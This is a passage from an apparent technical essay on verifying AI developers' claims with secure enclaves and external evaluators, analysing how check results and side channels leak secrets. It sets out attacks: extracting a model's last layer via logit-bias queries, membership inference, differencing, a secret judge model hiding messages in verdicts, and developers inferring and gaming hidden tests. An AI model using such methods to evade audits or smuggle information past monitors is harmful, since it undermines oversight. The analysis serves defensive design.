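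An embedded evaluator learns far more of the developer's secrets than a one-bit answer would reveal. She may overhear conversations, see unrelated projects, or learn how engineers approach a problem, and an output filter can't make her forget any of it. Charnock and colleagues suggest separate workspaces, company-owned devices, checks on whatever leaves the building, and a waiting period before an evaluator may join a competitor. American law imposes a one-year wait on some senior bank examiners. Several of these measures also reveal the inspector's secrets, because a developer that logs everything an evaluator does learns how she tests. Embedding evaluators therefore suits open-ended investigation better than secret questions like those for claim (a).

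Companies have begun to try it. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team has started to receive employee-like access and will publish its risk assessments. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November, but *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that these fall short of the employee-level access its chief executive had promised. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the arrangements are voluntary and that the companies still have considerable control over what outsiders can see. If the developer can keep an evaluator away from E, the evaluator is in much the same position as the enclave.

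Rival states would find employee-like access even harder to accept. International nuclear inspectors have more limited access. The inspected state must approve each inspector, may have them escorted, and admits them only to agreed points within declared facilities. Similar rules for AI would protect more of the state's secrets but would also keep inspectors away from any undeclared records stored elsewhere.

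## How the results of a check can reveal secrets

An enclave stops outsiders from reading what is inside it, but it doesn't restrict what its approved program sends out. Tlaie and Farrell distinguish these problems as input privacy and output privacy, and warn that someone can work backwards from a summary to the data or model behind it. Leakage is anything one party learns about the other's secrets beyond the agreed result.

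Bits give a rough measure of how much a result could leak. A result with k possible values carries at most log₂ k bits. For claim (a), a pass or fail carries one bit, the exact number of harmful answers out of 1,000 carries about 10, and a list marking each answer as harmful or not carries up to 1,000. Repeated small results can add up to a larger one. An inspector who may ask only whether the count is below some limit, but may choose a new limit for each run, can find the exact count in ten runs.

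### Honest results that imply more than they say

A model's full output probabilities reveal part of its design. The model's last layer receives h activations, where h is the model's width. It multiplies them by a table of weights W, with l rows and h columns, to get one score for each of the l tokens in the model's vocabulary. In the largest of Meta's first LLaMA models, h is 8,192 and l is 32,000.

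Because h is smaller than l, the scores cannot vary freely. If h were 2 and l were 3, every set of three scores would lie on one plane, and an observer who had seen two different sets could predict the third score in any later set from that set's first two scores. A real model's outputs likewise fill only h of their l dimensions. An observer can therefore find h by collecting outputs until each new one is a weighted sum of earlier ones, then counting how many were independent.

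*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) turned this into a practical attack. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model, fewer than 2,048 outputs showed no pattern, but beyond that the number of independent outputs stayed at 2,048, the model's width. The same outputs also revealed W, but only in a scrambled form, W·G, where G is an unknown table with h rows and h columns.

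Commercial interfaces at the time showed probabilities for only the five most likely tokens. But they also let customers raise the score of any token, so the researchers could push other tokens into the top five and collect the full list of probabilities a few at a time. For under $20, they recovered the last layers of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, whose widths were 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the widths of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI confirmed and asked them not to publish.

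After the researchers reported the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block it or make it more expensive. Hiding the probabilities would not have been enough, because as long as customers could adjust the scores, the attack worked from the chosen words alone, with about 15 times as many queries per score. An inspector's interface that returns only words can therefore still leak scores if it lets the test code adjust them.

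The last layer holds a small share of a model's weights. In the LLaMA example, W has about 262 million of the 65 billion weights, or 0.4%. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to other layers and no immediate practical use for the layer they had stolen.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same weakness. They could also detect some kinds of model update and identify a model from a single full output, which they point out can help hold developers accountable. An inspector could use this to check whether the model on sale has the same last layer as the audited one, though a match would not show whether the other layers are the same.

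Later work has found more traces of the last layer in a model's outputs. According to *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025), the outputs also lie on a many-dimensional ellipse whose shape depends on the last layer, but no known method can feasibly extract that ellipse from a large model. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (2026) describes a way to recover the numbers that go into the score-adjusting step.

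For claim (a), the amount released matters. If a check covers 1,000 answers of 100 tokens each, releasing the full probabilities for every token would give the inspector 100,000 outputs, far more than the LLaMA model's width of 8,192. Releasing them for only the first token of each answer would give 1,000 outputs, too few for this method to find the width.

The answers a model gives during a check can help someone copy what it does without learning its weights. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) describes attacks that train a substitute model using only the original's inputs and outputs. Hurel and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 statement that DeepSeek may have done this with automated queries. Copying a frontier model's general abilities would take far more than a thousand answers, but copying a narrow skill might take much less data.

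#### Finding out what the model trained on

Probabilities can also give away training data, because a model tends to assign higher probabilities to text that it trained on. In extreme cases, the model has memorised a passage and repeats it. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes how attackers exploit this to extract training text. Membership inference has a more modest aim, which is to find out whether a text that the observer already has was in the training data. For a text of n tokens, the observer computes

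L = −(1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ),

where p(tᵢ) is the probability that the model gave the i-th token after reading the tokens before it. If L is much lower than for similar texts that the model cannot have seen, the text was probably in the training data.

How much a flag from such a test proves depends on what the observer already believed. Suppose the test flags 60% of the documents that were in the training data and 5% of those that were not. If the observer thought a document had an even chance of being in the data, a flag raises that chance to 92%, but it raises a 1 in 100 chance to only 11%. Tests on a large model that saw each document only once have worse error rates than these.

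Tlaie and Farrell list membership inference among the tests evaluators could run, since it shows whether a model leaks private data. For claim (b), the test could give the publisher some evidence without anyone opening the dataset. But an inspector with the same probabilities could also test documents the agreement doesn't cover.

Counts can expose a single document with much more certainty. Suppose a developer lets the inspector count documents in its training data, as long as each released count is at least 100. The inspector asks how many documents mention diabetes and gets 41,207. It then asks how many mention diabetes but do not contain a certain patient's name, and gets 41,206. Both counts obey the rule, but their difference shows that exactly one document mentions diabetes and contains the patient's name.

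This is called differencing, and it also works over time. If the developer adds one supplier's data and repeats a count, the change in the count reveals information about that supplier's data. Checking each count separately cannot prevent this, so the usual defences are to add noise to the results or limit the total number of questions.

### Checks built to carry a message

The honest program in these examples leaks only what its results happen to imply. A dishonest inspector can choose what the results reveal, as in the earlier example where hidden test code used six marks to send the number of layers. A secret model can do the same and is harder to catch, because nobody can tell its purpose by reading its weights.

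Suppose the inspector uses a secret model to read and judge the developer's internal records. Like the secret filter described earlier, the model raises a false alarm whenever it detects a certain training technique, and otherwise it judges the records normally.

If the inspector initially believed there was a 50% chance that the developer used the technique, and expected a real violation in 2% of cases, the alarm raises the probability that the developer used the technique to 98%. The developer can appeal, but clearing its name makes the leak worse, because the technique is then the most likely explanation for the alarm. If the developer has committed no violation and doesn't use the technique, the inspector can also learn from the verdict of "no violation" that the developer doesn't use it.

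One bit cannot report both whether the developer complied and whether it uses the technique, so whenever the developer does use it, the trick deprives the inspector of the honest verdict. That would harm a regulator that wants to catch violations, but a rival state might care more about the technique.

An inspector could extract a larger secret one bit at a time over repeated checks. If the records include the model's configuration and the check runs weekly, the judge could send any model width below 16,384 in 14 weeks, one binary digit per week. It would only need the week's number to select the right digit. Schnabl and colleagues start each session in a fresh enclave with blank memory and no storage, partly to block covert channels, so the judge could not count the weeks itself. But the inspector could hide the week's number in its own encrypted input.

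An open-weight judge with agreed instructions makes this much harder. If the inspector supplies no secret input, the developer can run the judge on its own records beforehand and see the verdict that would leave the enclave. If the judge has to be secret, taking the majority vote of five models, suggested earlier as a defense against misleading text, would also help, provided the models came from independent suppliers. That seems adequate for a commercial audit, but a state might suspect its rival of controlling three of the five.

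### Running time, memory and error messages

Information can also leak through a side channel, an unintended path such as timing or power use. An inspector may need only a clock to measure how long a test took. Tlaie and Farrell associate side-channel attacks with elite attackers, such as state-sponsored groups, which is reasonable for measuring a chip's power use but may not apply to timing.

To generate a token, a graphics card has to read every weight used for that token from its memory. An H100 can read about 3.35 trillion bytes a second. If a model on one H100 takes 10 milliseconds per token, the card reads at most about 33.5 billion bytes per token, or about 17 billion weights at two bytes each.

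The size of the weight file reveals the total number of weights, even if the file is encrypted in the ordinary way. A 60-gigabyte file holds about 30 billion two-byte weights. If the model takes only 2 milliseconds per token, it can use at most 3.4 billion of them for each token. The inspector can then guess that the model consists of many specialised parts and uses only a few for each token. This calculation would be wrong if the software generated several tokens at once, but the inspector still learns more about the design from both numbers than from either alone.

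Crashes also reveal something about the design. A model stores intermediate results for every token it has read to avoid recomputing them. Suppose the 60-gigabyte model runs on an 80-gigabyte card and runs out of memory when a text reaches about 100,000 tokens. The spare 20 gigabytes allow about 200 kilobytes per token. A model with 48 layers that stores 2,048 two-byte numbers per token in each layer would need 197 kilobytes, but so would one with 24 layers and twice as many numbers in each. The crash therefore narrows the possible designs but doesn't identify which one the model uses.

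An error message may reveal a secret directly. Carlini and colleagues needed up to four million queries to find the width of babbage, but a message such as "expected 2,048 columns, found 1,024" would have revealed it. If a program fails while searching training data, its error message may include the name of the file it was reading, and that name may identify the supplier.

Even proofs meant to protect the data reveal some metadata. In the earlier Merkle tree example, the developer opens one document by handing over 20 neighbouring hashes. If every document sits at the same depth and the developer hasn't padded the tree with dummy entries, the inspector can infer from the number of hashes that the dataset has more than 524,288 documents and at most 1,048,576.

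Someone with access to the machine can learn more. Carlini and colleagues cite work from 2020 in which an attacker on the same server as a language model could recover the sizes of all its hidden layers. *JudgeStealer* (2026) describes LLM-FIN, an attack on models that run on small devices. The attack compares recordings of the device's activity with recordings from known models to predict the unknown model's family. An enclave should make such recordings harder to collect, but its host can still observe some of its activity.

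Hurel and colleagues rate a model's hardware and computing requirements as only a minor help to someone trying to rebuild it. This is probably true of each detail on its own, but a competitor that knew the total number of weights, the number used per token and the memory needed for long texts would have a fairly good idea of the architecture.

### What the developer learns about the test

If the developer runs the machine, most side channels help the developer. Suppose the enclave answers the 1,000 secret questions one at a time. The developer cannot read the questions, but it may be able to see how long each answer took. A refusal might end after 15 tokens, while a full answer might run to 500, so the developer can estimate how many questions the model refused.

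The developer also has the weights, so it can test guesses about the inspector's questions. It can run the model on every question from a public list and compare the lengths of the answers with those it inferred from the test. If the model's answers are reproducible and their lengths are spread evenly over 500 values, the chance of one accidental match is 1 in 500, and the chance of five in a row is about 1 in 31 trillion. The developer can therefore find out that the inspector reused an old question, and perhaps which list it came from, but it can't work out a new question this way.

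Questions can also leak if the server processes them in the same batch as other people's requests. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* mentions an attack called Quantamination, which exploits number-scaling settings that requests in the same batch share. A developer that could add its own request to the inspector's batch might use such an attack to learn about the questions. The server should therefore process the inspector's questions in a batch that contains no other requests.

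Outside an enclave, the developer can log the questions. Some developers offer certain customers "zero data retention", a promise to keep no record of their requests. Bucknall and colleagues say it is unclear whether developers apply this to outside evaluations, or whether anyone could verify that they do.

Scores reveal information about the test even if the questions never leak. Suppose the inspector reports 31 harmful answers and the developer may submit revised models for another run. The developer changes its model to refuse every question about chemistry, and the count falls to 12. The developer now knows that 19 of the 31 harmful answers involved chemistry. This is differencing again, this time done by the developer. After a few more runs, it would know roughly what the test covers and where its model fails.

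A developer that knows this can prepare for the next audit without making its model much safer. It can train the model to refuse the kinds of chemistry question that the test seems to contain, without addressing similar dangers elsewhere. If the inspector releases a verdict on each answer, the developer can also use the verdicts to train a copy of the inspector's marking model. *JudgeStealer* is about extracting judging abilities in this way. The developer could then practise against the copy as often as it liked.

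Published reports can reveal the size of a test and how the inspector scores it. If the reported failure rate is 7.7% in a category known to be small, the model most likely failed one question out of 13. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of a developer who knows that the inspector will judge a classifier by its true positive rate, the share of real cases that it catches. The developer can then raise that rate while making other measures worse. A filter that flagged every request as dangerous would have a true positive rate of 100%, but it would be useless because it would also flag every harmless request.

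Outsiders also read these reports. Hurel and colleagues rate access to evaluation data and results as a medium risk for attacks that bypass a model's safeguards, because the results reveal the model's known weaknesses. A detailed score that can help the developer pass the next test can therefore also help an attacker misuse the model before then.

### How few bits each secret needs

Some secrets are much easier to leak than others. The table gives rough sizes for four secrets and the smallest result that could carry each one if a dishonest program used every available bit. An honest program's results usually reveal far less about any particular secret.

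| Secret | Bits needed | Results that could carry it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the developer uses a certain method | 1 | One pass or fail |
| The main dimensions of an architecture, such as width and number of layers | About 60 | Six counts out of 1,000, or one list of 1,000 marks |
| The text of an 800-word document | About 5,000, after good compression | An answer of about 300 tokens |
| All the weights of a model with 100 billion of them, at 16 bits each | 1.6 trillion | Full probabilities from two tests of 1,000 questions |

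The document's position in this ranking depends on what the other side already has. Copying an unknown article takes thousands of bits, but confirming that a known article is in the dataset takes one bit. An architecture can also contain a new idea that a list of dimensions would not include, and describing that idea might take as many bits as a short document.

The last row assumes a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, answers of 500 tokens and 16 bits for each probability. One test would then release 800 billion bits, enough for a dishonest program to disguise half the weights as probabilities. The text of the same answers could carry at most about 8 million bits, so stealing all the weights that way would take nearly 200,000 tests. If each test released only a list of marks, it would take 1.6 billion tests.

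Restricting the result therefore protects the weights very well, but it does little to protect a yes-or-no fact about a method. A developer can protect such a fact better by keeping the files that reveal it out of the enclave. This is feasible for claim (a), because the test needs the weights and the inference code but no training records. For claim (b), a full replay needs both the training data and the training program, so even a check that returns only a pass or fail would have access to the developer's methods.

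## Limiting what leaves the enclave, including after a failed check

To limit leakage, the developer and the inspector can agree beforehand on a release rule that specifies which results leave the enclave, in what form, when, and to whom. The rule also has to cover failed checks, because after a failure both sides want to know more than the result.

For claim (a), both sides could receive only the word "pass" or "fail", at noon on an agreed day. A public registry like that of Schnabl and colleagues stops a developer from hiding a bad score but also reveals the score to its rivals. If only the inspector receives the result, as the procedure of Trask and colleagues allows, the developer can't use a series of scores to work out what the test contains.

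When a language model does the checking, the two sides also need to agree on the model, limits to its inputs and outputs, and a policy for where information may flow, according to *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025). The model must keep no memory between runs.

### How much a result can carry

Suppose a result has N possible values and an observer uses it to guess a secret. Let g be the chance that the observer's best guess would be right without the result. The observer can prepare at most N guesses, one for each value, and each has at most a chance g of being right. The result therefore raises the chance of a correct guess to at most N × g, even if a dishonest program chose the result.

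A result with N possible values carries at most log₂ N bits, and each extra bit at most doubles the observer's chance of guessing the secret. Two results with N₁ and N₂ possible values have N₁ × N₂ combinations, so the most they can carry together is the sum of their separate limits in bits.

The table shows this for a test of 1,000 questions with 500-token answers. One token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries about 17 bits. The activations come from a single layer that computes 8,192 numbers of 16 bits each for every token. The last column compares each result with the size of a model with a trillion 8-bit weights, or 8 trillion bits.

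| What leaves the enclave | Most it can carry | Runs needed to carry all the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 1 bit | 8 trillion |
| Number of harmful answers | About 10 bits | About 800 billion |
| Full text of the answers | About 8.5 million bits | About 940,000 |
| One layer's activations for the answers | About 66 billion bits | About 120 |

A program written to steal the weights, run once a day, would need about 2,600 years to send them out as text but only four months as activations. The glass-box design in *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* therefore needs its controlled exit, while a test that releases only text already protects the weights from direct theft.

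The limit protects smaller secrets less well. Baker and colleagues note that even a few kilobytes could reveal an algorithm or a little training data. The full text in the table is about a megabyte, which could hold hundreds of pages of source code. For a secret with only two possible values, such as whether the developer uses a certain training method, the limit gives no protection. A blind guess is right half the time, so g is 1/2, and the bound N × g is already 1 when N = 2.

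### Budgets for repeated questions

A release rule needs to limit the number of results as well as their size, because the bits released add up across results. In Rowstron's system for checking private code, a filter written in ordinary code blocks every reply except four permitted verdicts, so each reply carries at most 2 bits. With a limit of 40 questions, a session can release at most 80 bits. Rowstron concludes that an inspector could not extract a 256-bit encryption key.

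That is true of one session. After 80 bits leak, the chance of guessing a random 256-bit key is still at most 1 in 2¹⁷⁶. But four sessions could leak 320 bits, more than the whole key, so the budget has to cover all sessions held while the secret is still worth protecting.

Someone also has to count the questions asked across sessions. A fresh enclave retains nothing from earlier sessions, which is good for secrecy but resets any counter inside it to zero. In Rowstron's design, the developer signs a ticket for each session that states the maximum number of questions, and the enclave enforces that limit. The developer can then refuse to sign more tickets, which is reasonable because the limit protects the developer.

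The inspector also needs to limit how many models the developer may submit. Suppose a model's true rate of harmful answers is 6.2%, above the limit in claim (a). It still has about a 5% chance of giving fewer than 50 harmful answers to 1,000 randomly chosen questions. If the developer submits 20 slightly different versions and the inspector tests each on new questions, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. The inspector should count the submissions itself or read the count from a public log, since the developer would gain from resetting it.

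### Answers in words

Some checks are hard to reduce to a number or a verdict. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He (2026) let a language model inside an enclave answer questions about a private document in free text. In one example, the document describes the history of Old English, and its owner wants to hide certain names, including Mercia. Someone else may ask in which century the Vikings conquered the region, and should learn only "ninth century".

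Duddu and He point out that an enclave does not stop the model from repeating the secret names in its answers, so they train the model to resist attempts to extract them. A monitor then checks each answer and rewrites any that still reveal sensitive information. They report negligible leakage and a loss of less than six percentage points on other tasks.

This is suitable when the owner can list what is sensitive and trusts the model. It doesn't replace a limit on bits, because a 50-token answer can carry up to about 850 bits. A dishonest model could use "ninth century" and "the 800s" to signal different things, and a monitor that searches for names would flag neither phrase. Rewriting every answer, flagged or not, would disrupt simple codes like this. If an inspector needs an explanation, choosing it from 16 fixed sentences would limit it to 4 bits.

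### Protecting a secret of one bit

To protect a one-bit secret, the two sides have to control what the bit depends on. They can start by both approving the question, as the two sides did in a 2024 rehearsal that *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes. In *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute*, the enclave runs only questions within the agreed scope. If the scope check uses only the question, a refusal reveals nothing about the data.

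A developer may not be able to tell from the question alone what the answer would reveal. If it can run the judge itself, it can test this by copying its records, removing every trace of the secret training method from the copy, and running the check on both versions. If the verdicts differ, the check depends on the method, and the developer has grounds to object.

But an objection can also reveal the secret. If the developer refuses questions about a method only when it uses that method, the refusal shows that it does. The two sides should therefore agree on a list of forbidden subjects before the inspector proposes any questions, and the list should include methods the developer doesn't use. Sometimes the claim to be proved is itself the secret. A developer that wants to prove it doesn't train on its model's written reasoning can't hide whether it does, so it has to decide whether the proof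 is worth the disclosure.

Thresholds also need to be fixed, so that the inspector can't change them between runs and the developer can't propose one just above a count it already knows. If the software is deterministic and the threshold is fixed at 50, repeating the same test on the same model gives the inspector no new information.

#### Several judges

If the judge has to be secret, using the majority vote of five independent judges, as suggested earlier, makes it harder for the inspector to send itself a hidden signal. The enclave should release only the verdict and not the vote count, since a count from 0 to 5 can carry up to 2.6 bits.

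One dishonest judge can change the result only if the other four split evenly. Suppose each honest judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless records, independently of the others. The four would then split evenly on about one harmless record in 1,700. If a record is so ambiguous that each honest judge flags it half the time, the chance of an even split rises to 37.5%. An inspector who wanted to send a signal would therefore look for borderline questions. The developer can reduce this risk by insisting on questions with clear answers, which language models also judge most reliably.

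#### Fixed release times

If a program can delay its verdict, the delay also carries information. A pass or fail that can arrive in any of 60 minutes has 120 possible values, or almost 7 bits. Rowstron suggests making every reply take the same time, for instance 20 minutes, though he did not build this. A session of 40 questions would then take more than 13 hours. Releasing all the verdicts together at the end would be quicker, but the inspector could not use one answer to choose the next question.

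If the enclave reports at a fixed time, it also needs a rule for checks that haven't finished by then. Reporting "no result" adds a third possible value, which a program can produce on purpose by overrunning.

### Adding noise

Differential privacy is a standard method for publishing statistics about a dataset while hiding whether any particular record is in it. Let M be a program that adds some randomness to its results, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one record. M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

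P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S),

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. The smaller ε is, the less the result can depend on any one record.

Adding or removing one record changes a count by at most 1. To protect a count, the program adds a random number x drawn with probability density (ε/2) × e^(−ε|x|). The average size of this noise, called its scale, is 1/ε. Shifting the true count by 1 changes the density at any given result by a factor of at most e^ε, so the noisy count satisfies the definition.

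In the earlier diabetes example, two counts that differed by 1 exposed a single patient's document. With ε = 0.1, the program would add noise that changes each count by about 10 on average, so a difference of 1 would reveal very little. That much noise hardly affects a count in the tens of thousands.

Privacy loss also adds up here over repeated questions. Two counts at ε = 0.1 have a total ε of at most 0.2, which could raise a 50% guess about the patient to at most 55%. A hundred such counts have a total ε of up to 10, and since e¹⁰ is about 22,000, the guarantee is then practically worthless. An inspector who repeated one question 100 times could also average out most of the noise. More careful accounting gives a slower increase, but the program still needs a privacy budget and should stop answering when it runs out.

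Neither side should know the noise, since either could then subtract it. Each side can give the enclave a secret random number, and the enclave combines the two to generate the noise. If both sides commit to their numbers beforehand, a later replay can confirm that the program didn't choose the noise to carry a message.

#### What noise cannot hide

Differential privacy protects individual records, but a developer's secrets often involve many records. If 60% of a dataset came from another company's model, a noisy count would reveal it. A supplier of 50,000 documents also gets little protection, because the guarantee weakens with the number of records that change together. At ε = 0.1, the exponent in the privacy bound for 50,000 records is 5,000. A training method may affect every record in the developer's logs, so differential privacy may not hide its use.

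The program could randomise the verdict itself. To give a yes-or-no answer ε-differential privacy, it can report the truth with probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε) and the opposite otherwise. At ε = 0.1, the answer is right 52.5% of the time, which is no use to an inspector. At ε = 3, it is right 95% of the time, but an observer who started with an even guess about the true answer would also end up 95% sure of it, because the noise affects the inspector and everyone else equally.

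Differential privacy affects claim (b) most, because the claim is true only if the data contains none of the listed documents, and differential privacy makes it hard to distinguish zero documents from one. A count with noise averaging 10 would still reveal that a developer had used 5,000 of the publisher's articles, so it could support the weaker claim that the catalogue played no large part in training. Proving that no article was used requires an exact answer.

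### After a failed check

If the check on claim (b) fails, the publisher will want to know which article the program found, and the developer may want to show that the program made a mistake. Satisfying either side would release more information from the enclave, so the release rule should set in advance how much each side may ask for.

Baker and colleagues set out a series of steps for ambiguous findings. The inspector starts by asking for clarification, which arms-control treaties have often left to a standing commission of experts. The inspector can then examine the suspicious area more closely with the same methods, such as by taking more samples. After that, the two sides can allow the tests to output more, and finally let people see the records. The developer's own employees would look first, and the inspector would read the code only as a last resort. In an emergency, the inspector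 could demand that the developer switch off some or all of its computing clusters.

The order makes sense because the early steps release little. Another run of an approved test with a pass-or-fail result reveals one more bit, and an employee who already works with a record learns no new secret by reading it.

#### How many false alarms to expect

Suppose a language model in an enclave reads 10,000 records a day and wrongly flags 0.1% of them, or about 10. Reducing the daily result to one bit, for whether the model flagged anything, would make it useless because it would almost always be "yes". The chance of a day without a false flag is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000.

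The error rate would have to fall to one record in a million to limit false alarms to about one day in 100. A majority vote of five judges, each with an error rate of 0.1%, would easily achieve this if their errors were independent. But language models trained on similar text tend to make similar mistakes. If a tenth of one judge's errors are shared by all five, about one false flag a day remains.

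#### Appeals

*Auditor-in-a-Box* gives the developer a limited time to appeal a flag in one of two ways. The developer can make a very small change to the data, such as correcting a misspelled name, and show that the judge no longer flags the record. Or it can propose a second question whose answer explains the flag, for instance by showing that an apparent reference to a public figure is the name of an internal product. The judge considers either kind of appeal inside the enclave, under instructions that both sides have signed.

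Rinberg and colleagues seem too optimistic when they argue that a flagged developer has evidence to clear itself whenever the flag is wrong, and only then. They conclude that the procedure can settle almost any dispute, so the judge can safely be oversensitive. But a developer that did copy an article could also remove the flag by altering the one phrase that triggered it. The enclave therefore has to check that the change preserves the meaning, and that check can also be wrong. An innocent developer may have no record that explains the flag, or only one that exposes a different secret. A developer could also invent documents after being flagged, so an appeal should rely only on files that the developer committed to before the check.

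A dishonest developer could also keep trying until an appeal succeeds. To expose this, Rinberg and colleagues propose a public ledger that records every appeal and its outcome, with a few words summarizing each successful one. Nobody could edit the ledger afterwards. A long run of rejections would distinguish a dishonest developer from an honest one, whose ledger would show an occasional successful appeal.

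The ledger is worth having, but it doesn't record appeals that the developer tries in private. Because the judge is an open-weight model, the developer can test appeals on its own copy and submit only the one that works, which leaves the same single entry as an honest appeal. At least one judge in the appeal should therefore be a model that the developer cannot run. The summaries also release more information than the verdicts do. A six-token summary could carry about 100 bits, which anyone could read in a public ledger, so it would be safer to choose from a fixed list of reasons.

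#### Releasing only a hash

The enclave can also identify the offending item without revealing its contents. If the check on claim (b) finds a listed article, the enclave can release that document's salted hash from the Merkle tree. The developer can use the hash to find the document. The publisher cannot read the document from the hash, but it has proof of which one the check found, so the developer cannot substitute another if a court later orders it to produce the document.

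The same approach protects the inspector's questions in claim (a). The enclave can release hashes of the questions that produced harmful answers, and a third party can later open a few to check the marking.

A hash can leak information. A dishonest program could output any 256 bits and call them a hash, so the host program should accept only hashes that appear in the tree. Even then, a program with a million documents to choose from could send a 19- or 20-bit message by falsely flagging a document whose hash begins with those bits. The developer would see that the document was innocent and could appeal, but the message would already have left the enclave.

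### Technical faults and cover for a cheater

Computers also fail for ordinary reasons, such as a full disk or a damaged record. Either side can exploit this. The inspector's program could be written to crash when it finds a certain training method, which would send the inspector one bit of information. The developer could crash a run that was about to fail the check. Counting a fault as a pass gives the developer an easy way to cheat, but counting it as a failure penalizes honest developers for bad hardware.

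The two sides can instead agree to limit the number of faults. Suppose they run a check every day for 30 days and allow two faults, each followed by a repeat run. A third fault starts an investigation. There are 466 ways to place up to two faults among 30 days, so the faults can carry at most about 9 bits before an investigation begins, compared with 30 if there were no limit. By the same calculation, a program that may raise only a few false alarms before people examine it can't use them to send a long message.

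Critics can object that any tolerated error rate helps a cheater hide violations. If the judge wrongly flags 10 records a day, one real violation will usually bring the total to 11, which looks like an ordinary day. After months of false alarms, the inspector may also stop taking flags seriously.

Deterrence would weaken considerably if the inspector dismissed most flags as false alarms. A developer has reason not to cheat if the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught exceeds the gain from cheating. Suppose the loss is ten times the gain and the check flags half of all violations. The expected loss is then five times the gain. But if the inspector treats only one flag in ten as genuine, the expected loss falls to half the gain, so the developer would gain on average by cheating.

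Small daily excesses become visible over time. In a year, the judge would produce about 3,650 false flags, with a typical random variation of about 60, and one real violation a day would add 365. However, an error rate of 0.11% instead of 0.10% would also add 365. The inspector therefore has to know the error rate precisely and measure it on records that the developer didn't supply. Otherwise, a developer that cheated from the beginning would make its own violations part of the normal rate.

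Random investigation seems better. If the inspector fully investigates one flag in ten, chosen at random, a developer that commits one flagged violation a day has a 96% chance of exposure within 30 days. This requires one investigation a day, which may be too much for a small regulator but not for two states with a treaty to protect. The inspector can also keep the commitments to old records and recheck those records with better judging software, so a cheater has to worry about future detection. For cases that remain unclear, Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties, or penalties applied with some probability, to deter a developer from building a large violation out of many ambiguous ones.

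These replies work well against repeated cheating but much less well against a single violation. If the inspector investigates a random one in ten flags, a single violation has a 90% chance of escaping investigation. If one violation could do serious harm, the inspector has to investigate every flag, and the two sides have to accept the extra leakage or find a more accurate judge.

### What one bit can establish

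A single bit can summarise a lot of evidence. A pass on claim (a) is based on 1,000 answers, and the enclave can also require, for a pass, that the weights match the commitment and that every question was answered. If the questions are a fair sample, the inspector can conclude with about 95% confidence that the true rate of harmful answers is below 6.2%.

How much the bit should change the inspector's confidence depends on how often the check is wrong. Suppose the inspector thinks there is an 80% chance that a developer is complying, and that the check passes 99% of developers who comply and 5% of those who don't. A pass raises the inspector's confidence to almost 99%, and a failure lowers it to 4%. If the check instead passes half of the developers who don't comply, a pass raises the inspector's confidence only to 89%.

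The bit doesn't show whether the model gave 3 harmful answers or 49, what kind they were, or whether the model is getting worse between versions. An inspector who needs this information can ask for the release rule to include it. Releasing the count reveals about nine more bits per test, but this will often benefit the developer too, since a developer whose model gave only 3 harmful answers has good reason to let people know.

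## When the inspector does not trust the developer's hardware

Most of the checks described so far depend on an attestation report, which can be trusted only if the key that signs it stays secret inside the chip. Here the developer under suspicion may also be the host, which owns the chip, keeps it in its own building and has years of unsupervised access to it.

Researchers with physical access to commercial chips have extracted the chips' attestation keys. Anyone who holds such a key can sign a report that names the agreed program while running a different one.

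The usual safeguards would not reveal the forgery. The forger can include the inspector's nonce, list the right measurement, and insert a public key whose private half it holds. The inspector would see a valid report, encrypt its 1,000 questions with that public key, and get back an invented score. One key extracted from the hardware would therefore let the developer fake claim (a) and read the inspector's questions, while its own weights stayed as safe as before. Manufacturers can revoke a key once they know it has leaked, but a developer that had extracted one would not tell them.

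Scher and Thiergart point out that Nvidia did not design its enclaves to resist advanced physical attacks, and that AI chips have not had enough real-world testing to justify confidence in them. They rate the feasibility of using enclaves for evaluations between states as "medium", with one to four years of development.

A state with influence over the chip's maker might not have to attack the chip. Suppose the United States and China agree to inspect each other's data centres, and both use American chips. China would have to worry that the maker had helped forge reports from American data centres and had left a backdoor in the chips in Chinese ones. The United States would worry mainly about physical attacks. If both countries used Chinese chips, their positions would be reversed. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for any check built into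 AI chips.

### Where to run the check

Moving the machine changes who can touch it, and therefore who would have to collude to cheat.

| Where the check runs | Who could fake the result | Who could steal the weights |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's site | The developer with the chip's maker, or the developer alone if it can break the chip | An inspector who finds a flaw in the approved software or recruits an insider |
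| A third party's cloud | The developer with the cloud company, if they can break the chip or get the maker's help | The cloud company, if it can break the chip or get the maker's help |
| The developer's own cloud | As at the developer's site | As at the developer's site |
| A small data centre that both sides guard | A side that gets past the other's guards, or tampers with the chips before they arrive | The same |

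For a regulator auditing a company, a third party's cloud seems the best choice. The cloud company has no stake in the result, and many developers run their models on rented computers, so their weights are already there. Rival states have no such neutral option, because every cloud company answers to some government.

A cloud owned by the developer gives the inspector less protection than it seems to. The Gemini pilot ran on Google's cloud, so one of the two companies that must not collude was the developer. As Trask and colleagues acknowledge, Google also verified the attestation report, so an inspector who accepted Google's result was relying on Google alone for that step. This was a reasonable way to start with a model already on sale, but it would not be enough if the developer had a strong reason to fake its claim.

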